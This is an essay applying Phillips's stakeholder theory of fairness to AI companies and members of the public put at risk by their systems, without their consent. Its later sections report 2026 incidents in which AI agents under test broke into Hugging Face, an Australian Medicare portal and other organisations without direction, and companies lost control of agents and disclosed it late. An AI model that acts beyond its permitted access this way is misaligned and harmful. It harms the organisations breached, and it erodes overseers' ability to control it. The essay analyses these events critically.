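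A proxy does not need power of its own. Three retired teachers might campaign to save the trout in the river by a mill. They have no money and few followers, and the mill could ignore them without consequences. But if the townspeople care about the trout, the mill's managers have to consider the campaign, because they have an obligation to the town. Phillips adds that the environment can count in this way even if no activists represent it, so the trout would still matter if the teachers gave up, as long as the town still cared.

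He also sees similarities between this approach and the theory of civil disobedience, which Rawls described as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Protesters hope to persuade their fellow citizens that a law conflicts with principles those citizens already hold. Similarly, activists who cannot hurt a company become proxies if they persuade its employees or customers that it is acting against what they care about.

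A company does not have to consider everything that its normative stakeholders care about. If one of the mill's lenders loves opera, the mill does not therefore have to consider the opera house. Phillips speaks of a "vital interest" in the environment, which suggests that the concern must be serious. It presumably must also involve something that the company's conduct affects.

Protection through a proxy can be weak. The townspeople may care about the trout but care more about the 400 jobs, in which case the trout will probably lose. If the anglers moved away and people with no interest in fish moved into their houses, the trout would have no standing left, although the mill's waste would harm them as much as before. Likewise, if a company considered some distant group of people only because its employees worried about them, the group would lose its standing when the employees stopped worrying.

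### Non-stakeholders

Most people are non-stakeholders of most companies. A dentist in Lima is a non-stakeholder of nearly every company in Norway. She has given those companies nothing and cannot affect them, and they usually don't affect her either.

The category of non-stakeholder becomes controversial when the company affects the people in it. The village downwind of the mill is an example, provided that it has no influence over the authorities and nobody in the town cares about it. *Regarding Marginal Stakeholders* (2017) calls people in this position marginal stakeholders, which it defines as parties that are affected by a firm's actions but have no actual or foreseeable influence on its strategic goals. It argues that stakeholder theory should consider them specifically, and it criticizes discussions of stakeholder fairness for routinely excluding them.

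The complaint is partly right about Phillips. On his account, someone without influence can still be a normative stakeholder. The mill could easily replace one of its cleaners, but it has an obligation to her because it has accepted her work. His theory therefore protects powerless contributors better than a theory that counted only influence would. But the villagers have neither influence nor a contribution, and his theory gives managers no reason to consider them as stakeholders.

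In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Dogma*, the opening chapter of the 2003 book, Phillips allows for moral duties outside stakeholder theory. A manager can therefore still think it wrong to choke the villagers, but she cannot conclude this from either of the two tests.

### Priority

In the 2004 article, Phillips says that stakeholder theory can give managers some broad direction on dividing their time and money, but no algorithm. His main rule is that normative stakeholders take moral precedence over derivative ones.

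This rule follows from the principle of fairness, which gives a derivative stakeholder no claim of its own to weigh against the claims of normative stakeholders. Apparent conflicts between the two usually turn out to be conflicts among normative stakeholders. Suppose activists threaten a boycott that would eliminate 50 jobs unless the mill drops a timber supplier it has used for 20 years. The managers have to compare what they owe the supplier with what they owe the workers. Under the principle of fairness, the activists' demand matters only as evidence of the likely consequences of each choice. If the supplier is destroying a forest, that could be a good reason to drop it, but the reason would come from the town's concern for the forest or from some duty outside the theory, not from the threat.

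Normative stakeholders can take precedence without getting most of a manager's time. If a competitor or an activist group threatens the organisation's survival, Phillips thinks managers should spend as much effort on the threat as it requires. Normative stakeholders will generally accept this when they understand that it is in their interest. He compares this to people who spend more of their waking hours at work than with their families. Work does not necessarily matter more to them, because it may be what makes the time with their families possible.

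Phillips sees how someone could abuse this. A person who goes from one crisis at work to the next, always saying it is for his family but never seeing them, may be confused about his priorities. Similarly, normative stakeholders may come to doubt managers who neglect them for a long time. Phillips doesn't say how long is too long. If the mill's managers spent three months fighting a hostile campaign, the workers would have little to complain about. If the managers were still putting off every talk about safety and pay after three years, the campaign would begin to look like an excuse.

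The comparison is limited because a parent usually knows whether he is working for his family or avoiding them. Workers see only how managers spend their time and have to infer the motive. To be believed, managers would have to explain what the threat is and how dealing with it helps the workers.

### Voice and shares

Phillips argues that individuals and groups who contribute to an organisation should have some say in how managers run it. He regards talking to stakeholders as a moral obligation that also benefits the organisation, since it can reveal opportunities and prevent conflicts. He criticises managers who guess what people want, and companies that leave the human resources department to represent the employees and the public relations department to represent the town. He thinks managers at every level should talk to stakeholders themselves, as often and as thoroughly as is feasible.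 He neither requires nor rules out workplace democracy or seats on the board, and leaves the managers and stakeholders of each company to settle the arrangements.

Phillips argues that stakeholders should have a voice because contributors deserve a say. That reason covers only normative stakeholders, although he writes at one point that all stakeholders who want a voice should have one, which taken literally would include competitors. Managers might talk to an angry campaign group for months to try to prevent a blockade. If the group lost its supporters, managers could stop the talks without treating it unfairly.

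Phillips argues that a party's voice, and its share of the value the organisation creates, should depend on how much the party contributes. "Balancing" stakeholders' interests therefore doesn't mean treating them all equally. Suppose the mill sets aside $1.2 million for bonuses, and the night shift produces two-thirds of the paper with the same number of workers as the day shift. Equal treatment would give each shift $600,000. If output were a fair measure of contribution, Phillips's rule would give the night shift $800,000.

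Phillips concedes that most comparisons are harder than this, because capital, effort and customer loyalty have no common unit. He claims only that aiming at equity, rather than equality, gives managers some guidance. That guidance is fairly weak, because managers who want to favour lenders over workers can usually find a measure on which the lenders contributed more.

The rule has a more serious problem with safety. A cleaner at the mill works among tanks of bleaching chemicals. By most measures she contributes much less than a large lender, but she may be badly burned if the managers choose cheap tanks, while the lender can lose only money. Voice in proportion to contribution would still seem to give the lender more influence over the tanks. Phillips might reply that accepting a dangerous job is part of what the cleaner contributes. That would increase her say, though by an amount nobody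 can calculate. It seems more natural to give her a say about the tanks because they could burn her, however much she contributes, but Phillips's rule doesn't recognize that reason.

### Parties with more than one status

A party that passes the contribution test may also be powerful, which gives managers two separate reasons to attend to it. Suppose one customer buys 40 per cent of the mill's paper. The mill has an obligation of fairness to the customer because it has accepted the customer's money. The customer could also ruin the mill by leaving, and it uses this power to demand a discount that the mill could afford only by paying a small supplier late. The threat does not entitle the customer to anything beyond fair treatment. If the managers give in, they should do so for the sake of the workers and other creditors who would suffer if the customer left. They would also have to count the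 harm to the supplier, because the mill has an obligation of fairness to it too.

People often have several roles. A machine operator may own shares in the mill, live in the town and belong to the group that wants to save the trout. The mill has obligations to her for her work and her capital, and to the town for its roads. Her membership of the group gives her no claim on the mill. But because she is an employee who cares about the trout, she helps make the group a proxy for the mill's stakeholders.

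It can be difficult to tell whose contribution a company has accepted when it employs people indirectly. Phillips and colleagues point out that whom people see as a stakeholder depends on where they draw the boundary of a firm, and that outsourcing and gig work have blurred that boundary. They mention contracts in which one company dictates how another must treat its own workers. The contribution test helps somewhat because it does not depend on who signed the contract. The mill accepts its cleaner's work every night, even if an agency employs her.

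A party's status can also change. A campaign group becomes a derivative stakeholder when it attracts enough supporters to affect a firm, and may cease to be one when they drift away. A powerless party can therefore gain managers' attention by becoming more of a threat, but this gives it no claim to better treatment, and the managers may respond by trying to defeat it. If the mill instead hired the group to monitor the river and used its reports, the group would become a normative stakeholder.

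Normative standing lasts longer than derivative standing because it depends on what the company has already accepted from the stakeholder. A man who worked at a mill for 30 years and is now too ill to leave his house can no longer help or harm anyone there. If the mill has not yet given him a fair return for his work, it still owes him one. Managers would no longer have a reason to consider a competitor who had also lost the ability to help or harm the mill.

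## Where does the theory place people endangered by AI without their agreement?

A reader can apply Phillips's tests of contribution and power to frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems. The works in which he sets out these tests do not discuss AI, so the results are inferences.

### What the companies admit

The question matters more because these companies themselves say they might cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has collected public statements by the leading developers. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic", referring to AI systems that would far outperform people. It added that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to control it. Earlier that year, Dario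 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Anthropic worried mostly about dangers to "the lives of millions of people".

Some in the industry disagreed. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fears that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once warned of human extinction, but in a 2025 essay he expected the changes AI brings to be "impressive but manageable".

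The warnings became more immediate in 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter about the risk that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's new chief scientist. The same month, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, hacked into another company. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), described it as evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

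These statements do not establish how large the risk is. A company may gain from calling its product dangerous, because that makes it sound powerful. But its managers can hardly claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

### Party by party

Investors, staff and paying users are clearly normative stakeholders. A person who uses a free version may also have contributed if the company willingly uses her corrections to improve the product. It is harder to say whether people contribute when a company trains its system on their writing.

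A community that hosts a data centre, a building full of computers that run AI systems, is a normative stakeholder if the company has accepted something from it. Suppose a county rezones farmland for the building, widens a road and lets the company draw on its water supply. The company applied for all of this, so it has clearly accepted it. Households just across the county line may hear the cooling fans all night but have supplied nothing, so they are in the same position as the village downwind of the paper mill.

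A government that buys the company's products is a customer, and one that pays for its research has contributed in another way. Any government that can regulate the company, sue it or shut it out of a large market is at least a derivative stakeholder. The government of a small, poor country may be neither a contributor nor a derivative stakeholder if the company could leave that market with negligible loss.

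Organised critics usually have standing only if someone powerful might listen to them. In a May 2026 letter, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal that let OpenAI complete its restructuring as a for-profit business, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition was opposing OpenAI, not contributing to it, so managers had reason to consider its letter mainly because Bonta might act on it.

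One person who never uses AI can hardly affect the company, but large numbers of such people can protest, sue, or vote for a government that will regulate it. They cannot easily boycott the company because they have not bought anything from it, though they could avoid other businesses that buy its products.

People not yet born can do none of these things. If the company lasts, some of them will eventually work for it or buy from it, and it will then owe them fairness, but it is taking the risk now. Living people can campaign for future generations, but then the campaigners have the power.

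| Party | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Normative | The company has accepted their capital |
| Staff | Normative | The company has accepted their work |
| Paying users | Normative | The company has accepted their fees |
| Communities hosting data centres | Normative, as a rule | The company has accepted land, water, roads or other local services |
| Governments | Normative if they buy from or support the company; otherwise derivative if they have power over it | They may contribute, regulate, sue or close a market |
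| Organised critics | Derivative if they have influence or if contributors share their concern; otherwise non-stakeholders | They have usually contributed nothing, but some can do damage |
| People who never use AI | Non-stakeholders, except so far as they can act together or contributors care about them | They have contributed nothing, and one person alone has almost no power |
| People not yet born | Non-stakeholders, unless contributors care about them | They have contributed nothing and cannot vote, protest, sue or boycott |

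### Why the endangered woman is not a derivative stakeholder

Derivative status depends on having power over the company, not on having a weaker claim on it. A criminal who is able to steal the company's software is therefore a derivative stakeholder. The woman on the other continent, whose life the company puts at risk and who can do nothing about it, is not a stakeholder of either kind.

Suppose a rival is about to release a similar system, and a company's managers are deciding whether to spend six more months on safety tests. The rival is a derivative stakeholder, so its threat to the company gives them a reason to hurry. If they skip the tests, a woman who never agreed to the risk would be in more danger, but under the theory that is no reason to wait.

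The theory gives people endangered by AI without their agreement some indirect protection. A worldwide catastrophe would also kill the company's engineers, investors and customers, and a company that risks these contributors' lives may well be treating them unfairly. If managers delay a dangerous AI system for the contributors' sake, outsiders are safer too. But contributors might accept a risk that outsiders would refuse, because they get salaries, profits or a useful product in return. A smaller disaster might also not harm the contributors at all. If an AI agent shut down the power grid of a country where the company had no staff, investors or customers, people in hospitals there could die without any contributor being hurt.

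OpenAI might reply that she stands to gain from AI as well. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". Even if that is true, she would be a beneficiary who has contributed nothing, like the travellers who drink from the households' free tank.

The public's power is also unevenly distributed. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Bonta filed against OpenAI in November 2026, names the People of the State of California as plaintiff. Californians elect their attorney general, so OpenAI has to take them seriously even if they have never used its products. The woman has no such official. She would benefit if the court ordered safer testing, but only because of the power Californians have.

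Even a government with plenty of power may hesitate to use it. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but another government that depended on the industry might not.

People also mostly sue or boycott over harm that has already happened. A court can order a company to stop something before the worst happens, which is part of what California wants. But after a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts and nobody to bring a case, so the public would lose its power when it had the most reason to use it.

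### Hugging Face

AI companies' agents did break into outside organisations in 2026, though on a much smaller scale. These incidents show how companies treated outsiders in practice, but the outsiders were organisations with staff and lawyers, so they had more power than the woman does.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. They were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Modal Labs was also a victim, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

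OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, and the California Attorney General repeats this account in the complaint. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

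Hugging Face could investigate the attack and publish its findings, so it was at least a derivative stakeholder. If OpenAI was also using Hugging Face's platform to share models, Hugging Face was a supplier and therefore a normative stakeholder. But it would be strange to think the break-in less wrong if the two companies had never done business. Neither of Phillips's tests captures the wrong of breaking in.

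Most of the pressure on OpenAI came from parties other than Hugging Face. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But a coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

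California's lawsuit followed on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a wrong against the public at large, and of breaking the state's unfair competition law. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to IBTimes UK. Losing control of an agent does not always mean that it attacked somebody. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out his company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

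OpenAI had made some changes before California sued. Axios reported on 30 July that, according to Altman, the attack had forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, monitoring agents more closely and restricting their internet access. Legal pressure might have been foreseeable by then.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's experience shows more clearly how long an outsider can wait to hear of a breach. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

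Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and texts that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

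On 24 September the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, which would mean paying for part of their own protection from AI agents.

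Albanese announced on 10 November that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but the government did not publish the review's findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government plans to create an AI safety regulator (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026) and to require companies to report such incidents. It is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent them. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. According to a report carried by HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no existing law and the police had opened no investigation.

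### The organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that the company had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. The public disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest test, and nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It is less clear when Anthropic first told each of the three organisations.

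Anthropic seems to have faced less pressure than OpenAI. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but it was OpenAI that he sued in November. Anthropic also appeared before the Australian committee, where it said it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites.

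### Duty or power?

If the companies were responding to duty, they would probably tell every victim promptly, including those that would never have found out. If they were responding to power, they would probably tell influential victims first and do more once governments became angry.

Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI disclosed the breach out of duty. Kwon agreed with the committee that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. Until then, Australia did not know about the breach, so it was not pressing OpenAI about it. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

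But OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before the company wrote. By then the Hugging Face attack had made the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a public scandal, and admitting a breach may have seemed safer than waiting for someone else to find it. Kwon travelled to Sydney and the company apologised publicly after the prime minister's rebuke. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. They also said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

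According to the HeadTopics report, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email. This fits neither explanation well, because the company might have used that meeting to break the news whether it cared mainly about powerful people or felt a duty to tell the victim quickly. Perhaps Altman did not know about the breach, or the company was still collecting facts.

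The known record does not show whether OpenAI acted from duty or in response to power. If it told the smaller and weaker organisations among the 100 or more as quickly as it told governments (for example, a village clinic as quickly as a ministry), that would be good evidence of duty. The total alone does not show how soon each organisation was told.

Phillips's theory holds under either answer, because it is about what companies ought to do. The answer matters more to people whose only standing is derivative. Australia could respond to a late email with an inquiry, a new regulator and perhaps a new criminal offence, but an individual bystander would have had to rely on the company to do the right thing.

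### Staff who speak for the public

People who never use AI could also count because engineers care about them, as the trout in the mill's river counted because of the townspeople. The best example so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by Willison's count. *Pacing the Frontier* argued that "industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time to deal with the risks.

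The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. Employees usually address letters of protest to their employers. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI, for example, had urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Phillips thinks contributors should have this kind of voice in running a company. The July signatories went to the government because, they wrote, each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If they are right, a company might not slow down even if it listened to its staff, because its rivals would carry on.

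The signatories were also speaking for themselves. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the letter, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." An engineer who fears a worldwide catastrophe fears for herself too, and a company owes her fairness because she is in danger, whether or not she thinks about the woman on the other continent. Her fear for herself makes her concern more reliable, at least for dangers that would reach them both, but it helps less with dangers that would reach only the woman.

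Staff also disagreed about what they wanted. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped that they would not become excessive. On Phillips's account a company owes its staff a hearing, but managers cannot work out how to treat the public from a letter whose signatories differ this much.

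The companies' public replies committed them to little. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement and that Meta declined to comment. Amodei had signed the letter himself, so Anthropic's staff were hardly pressing a reluctant management.

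Like the trout's, this standing lasts only as long as the concern behind it, and managers could weaken it by hiring only people who aren't worried about the risk. Automation could also weaken it. According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, they may need far fewer engineers, so managers would have fewer employees whose concern for the public they had to take into account.

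## Could the endangered public count as contributors to an AI company?

A bystander who matters to a company only because its engineers worry about her has no standing of her own. She would have standing if the company had accepted a contribution from her, which doesn't require a contract. The endangered public might have contributed by writing the text that AI systems learn from, by paying for public services that the companies use, or by bearing the risk from AI. People not yet born need a different argument because they have had no chance to contribute. Even for those who have contributed, Phillips's principle gives a fair return, which may leave them in as much danger as before.

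### Writing and pictures

AI companies train their chatbots on vast amounts of text and images, most of it made by people who have never dealt with the companies. The 1997 principle requires of the company only that it accept contributions voluntarily. AI companies clearly do, because they seek out the material, copy it and know that other people made it.

Phillips's 2003 book makes it harder to count people whose writing an AI company copies as contributors, because he excludes activists and the natural environment partly for not having contributed voluntarily. But in his view the organisation had accepted nothing from them either, so he did not have to decide how to treat people who, like these writers, never chose to give what a company accepted from them.

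Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, explain how little choice these people have. Companies collect text from websites in bulk without notifying the writers or letting them refuse. A site's owner can post a file asking collectors to stay away, but it is not legally binding. A writer who finds out later cannot really withdraw her work, because its influence stays in the trained system and even retraining may not remove all of it.

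If contributors must act voluntarily, a company that takes authors' books without asking owes them no fair return, though it would owe them one if it had asked permission. This is as perverse as saying that a mill has no obligation to its labourers because it forced them to work. Phillips would do better to require only that the company accept the contribution voluntarily, as the 1997 wording does.

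A writer still has to show that she carried some of the burden of a cooperative scheme. Suppose that in 2009 a woman blogged about growing tomatoes for her own reasons, and an AI company later copied the blog at no loss to her. A novelist does not owe part of her royalties to every author she has read, and the company can claim to be one more reader. That claim is weaker when the text comes from a shared project, such as Wikipedia or a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. These projects survive because enough of their users also write for them. A company that copies the whole forum and gives nothing back is free-riding, like a newcomer who uses the well without helping to pay for it.

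The best-known payment to writers came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in 2024. According to The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the company's chatbot, Claude, on their books was fair use, which in American copyright law allows some copying without permission. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial that might have cost it hundreds of billions.

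A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The administrators wrote on the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website that they expected to send about 70 per cent of each award in the week of 23 November, and the rest once Anthropic has made its final payment into the fund. About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and some of them hope to recover more by suing separately.

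The settlement is poor evidence that AI companies regard writers as contributors, because Anthropic is paying for how it acquired and stored the books. It also bought millions of printed books and scanned them for training, and the settlement gives their authors nothing for that use, although Claude may have learned just as much from them. Under the principle of fairness, both groups of authors would have the same claim. The fair use doctrine determines whether copying was lawful, not whether the copier owes a return, so a company can obey copyright law and still be a free-rider.

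Even if writers do count as contributors, most of them have only a tiny claim. Suppose a company trains its system on 10 trillion words, a woman has posted 100,000 of them, and the company sets aside $10 billion a year to share among the writers in proportion to how much they wrote. She would receive $100 a year. Phillips thinks that a stakeholder's voice should also depend on contribution, which would give her one hundred-millionth of the writers' total say. Both her payment and her say depend on how much she wrote, so neither would increase if the system became more dangerous.

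Her sister, who has never posted anything, would get no money and no say, although she is in the same danger. Small children and people who have never been online would also get neither. The company could also pay every writer in full and then release the system without testing it.

### Public goods and the community

An AI company uses much that the public pays for. Public universities did some of the research behind its methods, courts enforce its contracts, and its data centres need roads and a power grid. The company cannot refuse some of these benefits, so it may merely receive them rather than accept them. But it has plainly accepted a research grant it applied for or a power line it asked the grid operator to build.

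Taxes are compulsory, which makes taxpayers look like involuntary contributors too. If a county votes to widen the road to a data centre, a resident who opposed the plan still has to pay for it. Yet Phillips counts the local community as a normative stakeholder, which he could not do if every contributor had to volunteer. The sensible reading is that the county contributes voluntarily, through its council, and the resident has a claim as a member of the county.

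The same reasoning can apply to a state or a country, but is hard to apply to all of humanity. No council or parliament acts for everyone in the world, and nobody has decided on humanity's behalf to give an AI company anything. The woman on the other continent may live in a country that has given the company no grants, land, roads or power.

The word "community" is loose enough that someone might try to stretch it further. Dunham, Freeman and Liedtka called this looseness "the Problem of Community" in *Enhancing Stakeholder Practice* (2006) and treated it as typical of stakeholder theory's trouble with definitions. They also identified two newer kinds of community, the virtual advocacy group and the community of practice. Programmers who answer one another's questions online might be a community of practice, wherever they live. But their claim under Phillips's principle would rest on the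 answers they wrote, whether or not they counted as a community.

A later paper by Phillips and Freeman tried to explain the sources and limits of what organisations owe to communities, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. If these obligations come from fairness, an organisation owes them only to communities that contribute to it. A "global community" of everyone the company endangers would have only the danger in common. Counting it as a stakeholder would bring back the "affected by" half of Freeman's definition, which Phillips had dropped.

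Supply chains add more contributors than public spending does. A miner who digs the copper for a data centre's cables works for the company's benefit, though several firms stand between them. In a forthcoming paper listed on the same site, Phillips, Judith Schrempf-Stirling and Harry Van Buren reject the criticism that stakeholder theory struggles with exploited people outside a company's direct business relationships. This supports counting the miner, who has contributed work, and perhaps her neighbours if the mine uses their water, but not a farmer in the next province who has supplied nothing.

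A defender of the public goods route could point to a much older contribution. AI systems depend on mathematics that people in many parts of the world developed over thousands of years, including the numerals that came from India, so in that sense humanity has contributed. But a woman living in India today did not help develop the numerals. The company would owe her something for them only if she had inherited the claim, and it is not obvious that anyone inherits a claim to a fair return for a discovery that everyone has been free to use for centuries.

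The public goods route mostly favours countries that can afford research and attract data centres. Their governments tend to have power over the companies already, so their citizens often need this route least. Their gains would also be limited. If a government spent $40 million on research that a company later turned into a profitable product, the government might fairly ask for royalties, free access for its hospitals, or more tax. The company could agree to all three and still put the lives of the country's citizens at the same risk.

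### Bearing the risk

Phillips (1997) refers to "sacrifice or contribution", so someone who gives a company nothing might still qualify by sacrificing something. Suppose six more months of tests would cost an AI company $2 billion and would remove a one-in-10,000 chance that its system kills everyone. The company skips the tests and keeps the money, and about 8 billion people bear the risk. Insurers charge for bearing risk and investors expect a return for it, so on this argument the public is providing the same service without being paid.

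The comparison with investors is weaker than it looks. The company owes an investor a return because it uses her money, and she takes on risk by handing it over. The woman on the other continent gives the company nothing. The company would still save $2 billion by skipping the tests if nobody lived on her continent, whereas without investors it might have had no system to test. The danger to her is a side effect of the saving.

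A company sometimes uses the people it endangers. A maker of driverless cars that tests them on public streets learns from how pedestrians behave, so the pedestrians may have a modest claim as contributors. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of them. Supplying that useful information was arguably a contribution, but suffering the break-in was not. The same distinction would apply to someone who reported a dangerous fault in an AI system after it had hurt her. Victims of a catastrophe that left nobody to report it would not contribute in this way, because the company would learn nothing from them.

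People can also contribute by holding back. Hart's version of the principle was about people who accept restrictions on their freedom, and a government that could ban an AI system but allows it might be making that kind of sacrifice. The woman makes no such sacrifice, because she could not stop the company if she tried.

If bearing the risk did count as a contribution, every living person would be a contributor, including those who have never written anything or paid tax. But the principle requires a return in proportion to the benefits accepted. The benefit here is the $2 billion the company saved, or 25 cents for each of 8 billion people.

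A person might reasonably want at least $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death. If everyone in the world asked for that much, the company would owe $8 trillion, far more than the cost of running the tests. A rule that made the company pay what people would charge for the risk might therefore protect them very well. But the rule would be based on what people stand to lose, not on fairness in Phillips's sense. Max Clarkson, another stakeholder theorist, counted people whom a firm puts at risk as involuntary stakeholders, without having to treat their danger as a contribution to the firm.

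### People not yet born

Future people cannot contribute to an AI company by writing text, paying taxes or bearing risk, because they do not exist yet. Corvino's *Why we need future generations* describes the "non-reciprocity problem", which arises for any theory that bases justice on exchange. Future people cannot affect the wellbeing of people living now, so the living can free-ride on them without fear of punishment.

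Corvino nevertheless defends a direct form of reciprocity with future people. One argument of that kind is that the living already benefit from the prospect of having successors. A researcher may spend her career on a cure that will take 80 years to find, and the work would seem rather pointless if she knew nobody would be alive to use it. An AI company whose staff hope to help later generations gets some of this benefit. But future people do nothing to provide it and give nothing up, so a company that benefits merely from expecting them to exist has no sacrifice of theirs to repay.

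Indirect reciprocity avoids this difficulty because those who benefit reciprocate by helping someone else. Suppose the grandparents of the five households dug their well and have since died. The households cannot return the favor, but they can maintain the well for their own grandchildren. Similarly, an AI company that has built on the work of dead mathematicians could reciprocate by leaving later generations better off. *On Firms and the Next Generations* suggests systems of indirect reciprocity as one of four ways to bring the next generations into business ethics. Another relies on stakeholders' affinity with the next generation, much as the trout were protected while the townspeople cared about them.

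But it is not clear why future people would have a claim of their own. If the households owe the debt to the grandparents, the grandchildren only receive the payment. A man who borrows $50 from a friend and later gives $50 to the friend's son, as the friend asked, has met his obligation to the friend. The son may never have had any claim on him. Future people would then be beneficiaries of an obligation to the dead, and the dead would be the normative stakeholders.

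The size of the repayment is also a problem. If the company owes future people as much as it received from the past, it might claim to have met that debt already by giving them better medicines and cheaper energy, even while running a serious risk that nobody would live to enjoy them. The households at the well could not excuse a gamble with poison by pointing out that they had also fitted a better pump. The gamble is wrong because it endangers the people who will drink the water, whether or not the households have repaid their grandparents.

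In *A social contract approach to sustainability*, Danese considers a similar gap in a theory that bases a firm's obligations on an agreement among its stakeholders. In the model Danese examines, stakeholders invest in the firm over time, which future people cannot do. Danese discusses three repairs. The first is an agreement among heads of families, who care about their descendants. The second is an agreement among stakeholders of every generation at one imaginary meeting. Danese prefers the third, an agreement behind a thick "veil of ignorance", Rawls's device of having people choose rules without knowing their own place in the world, including their generation.

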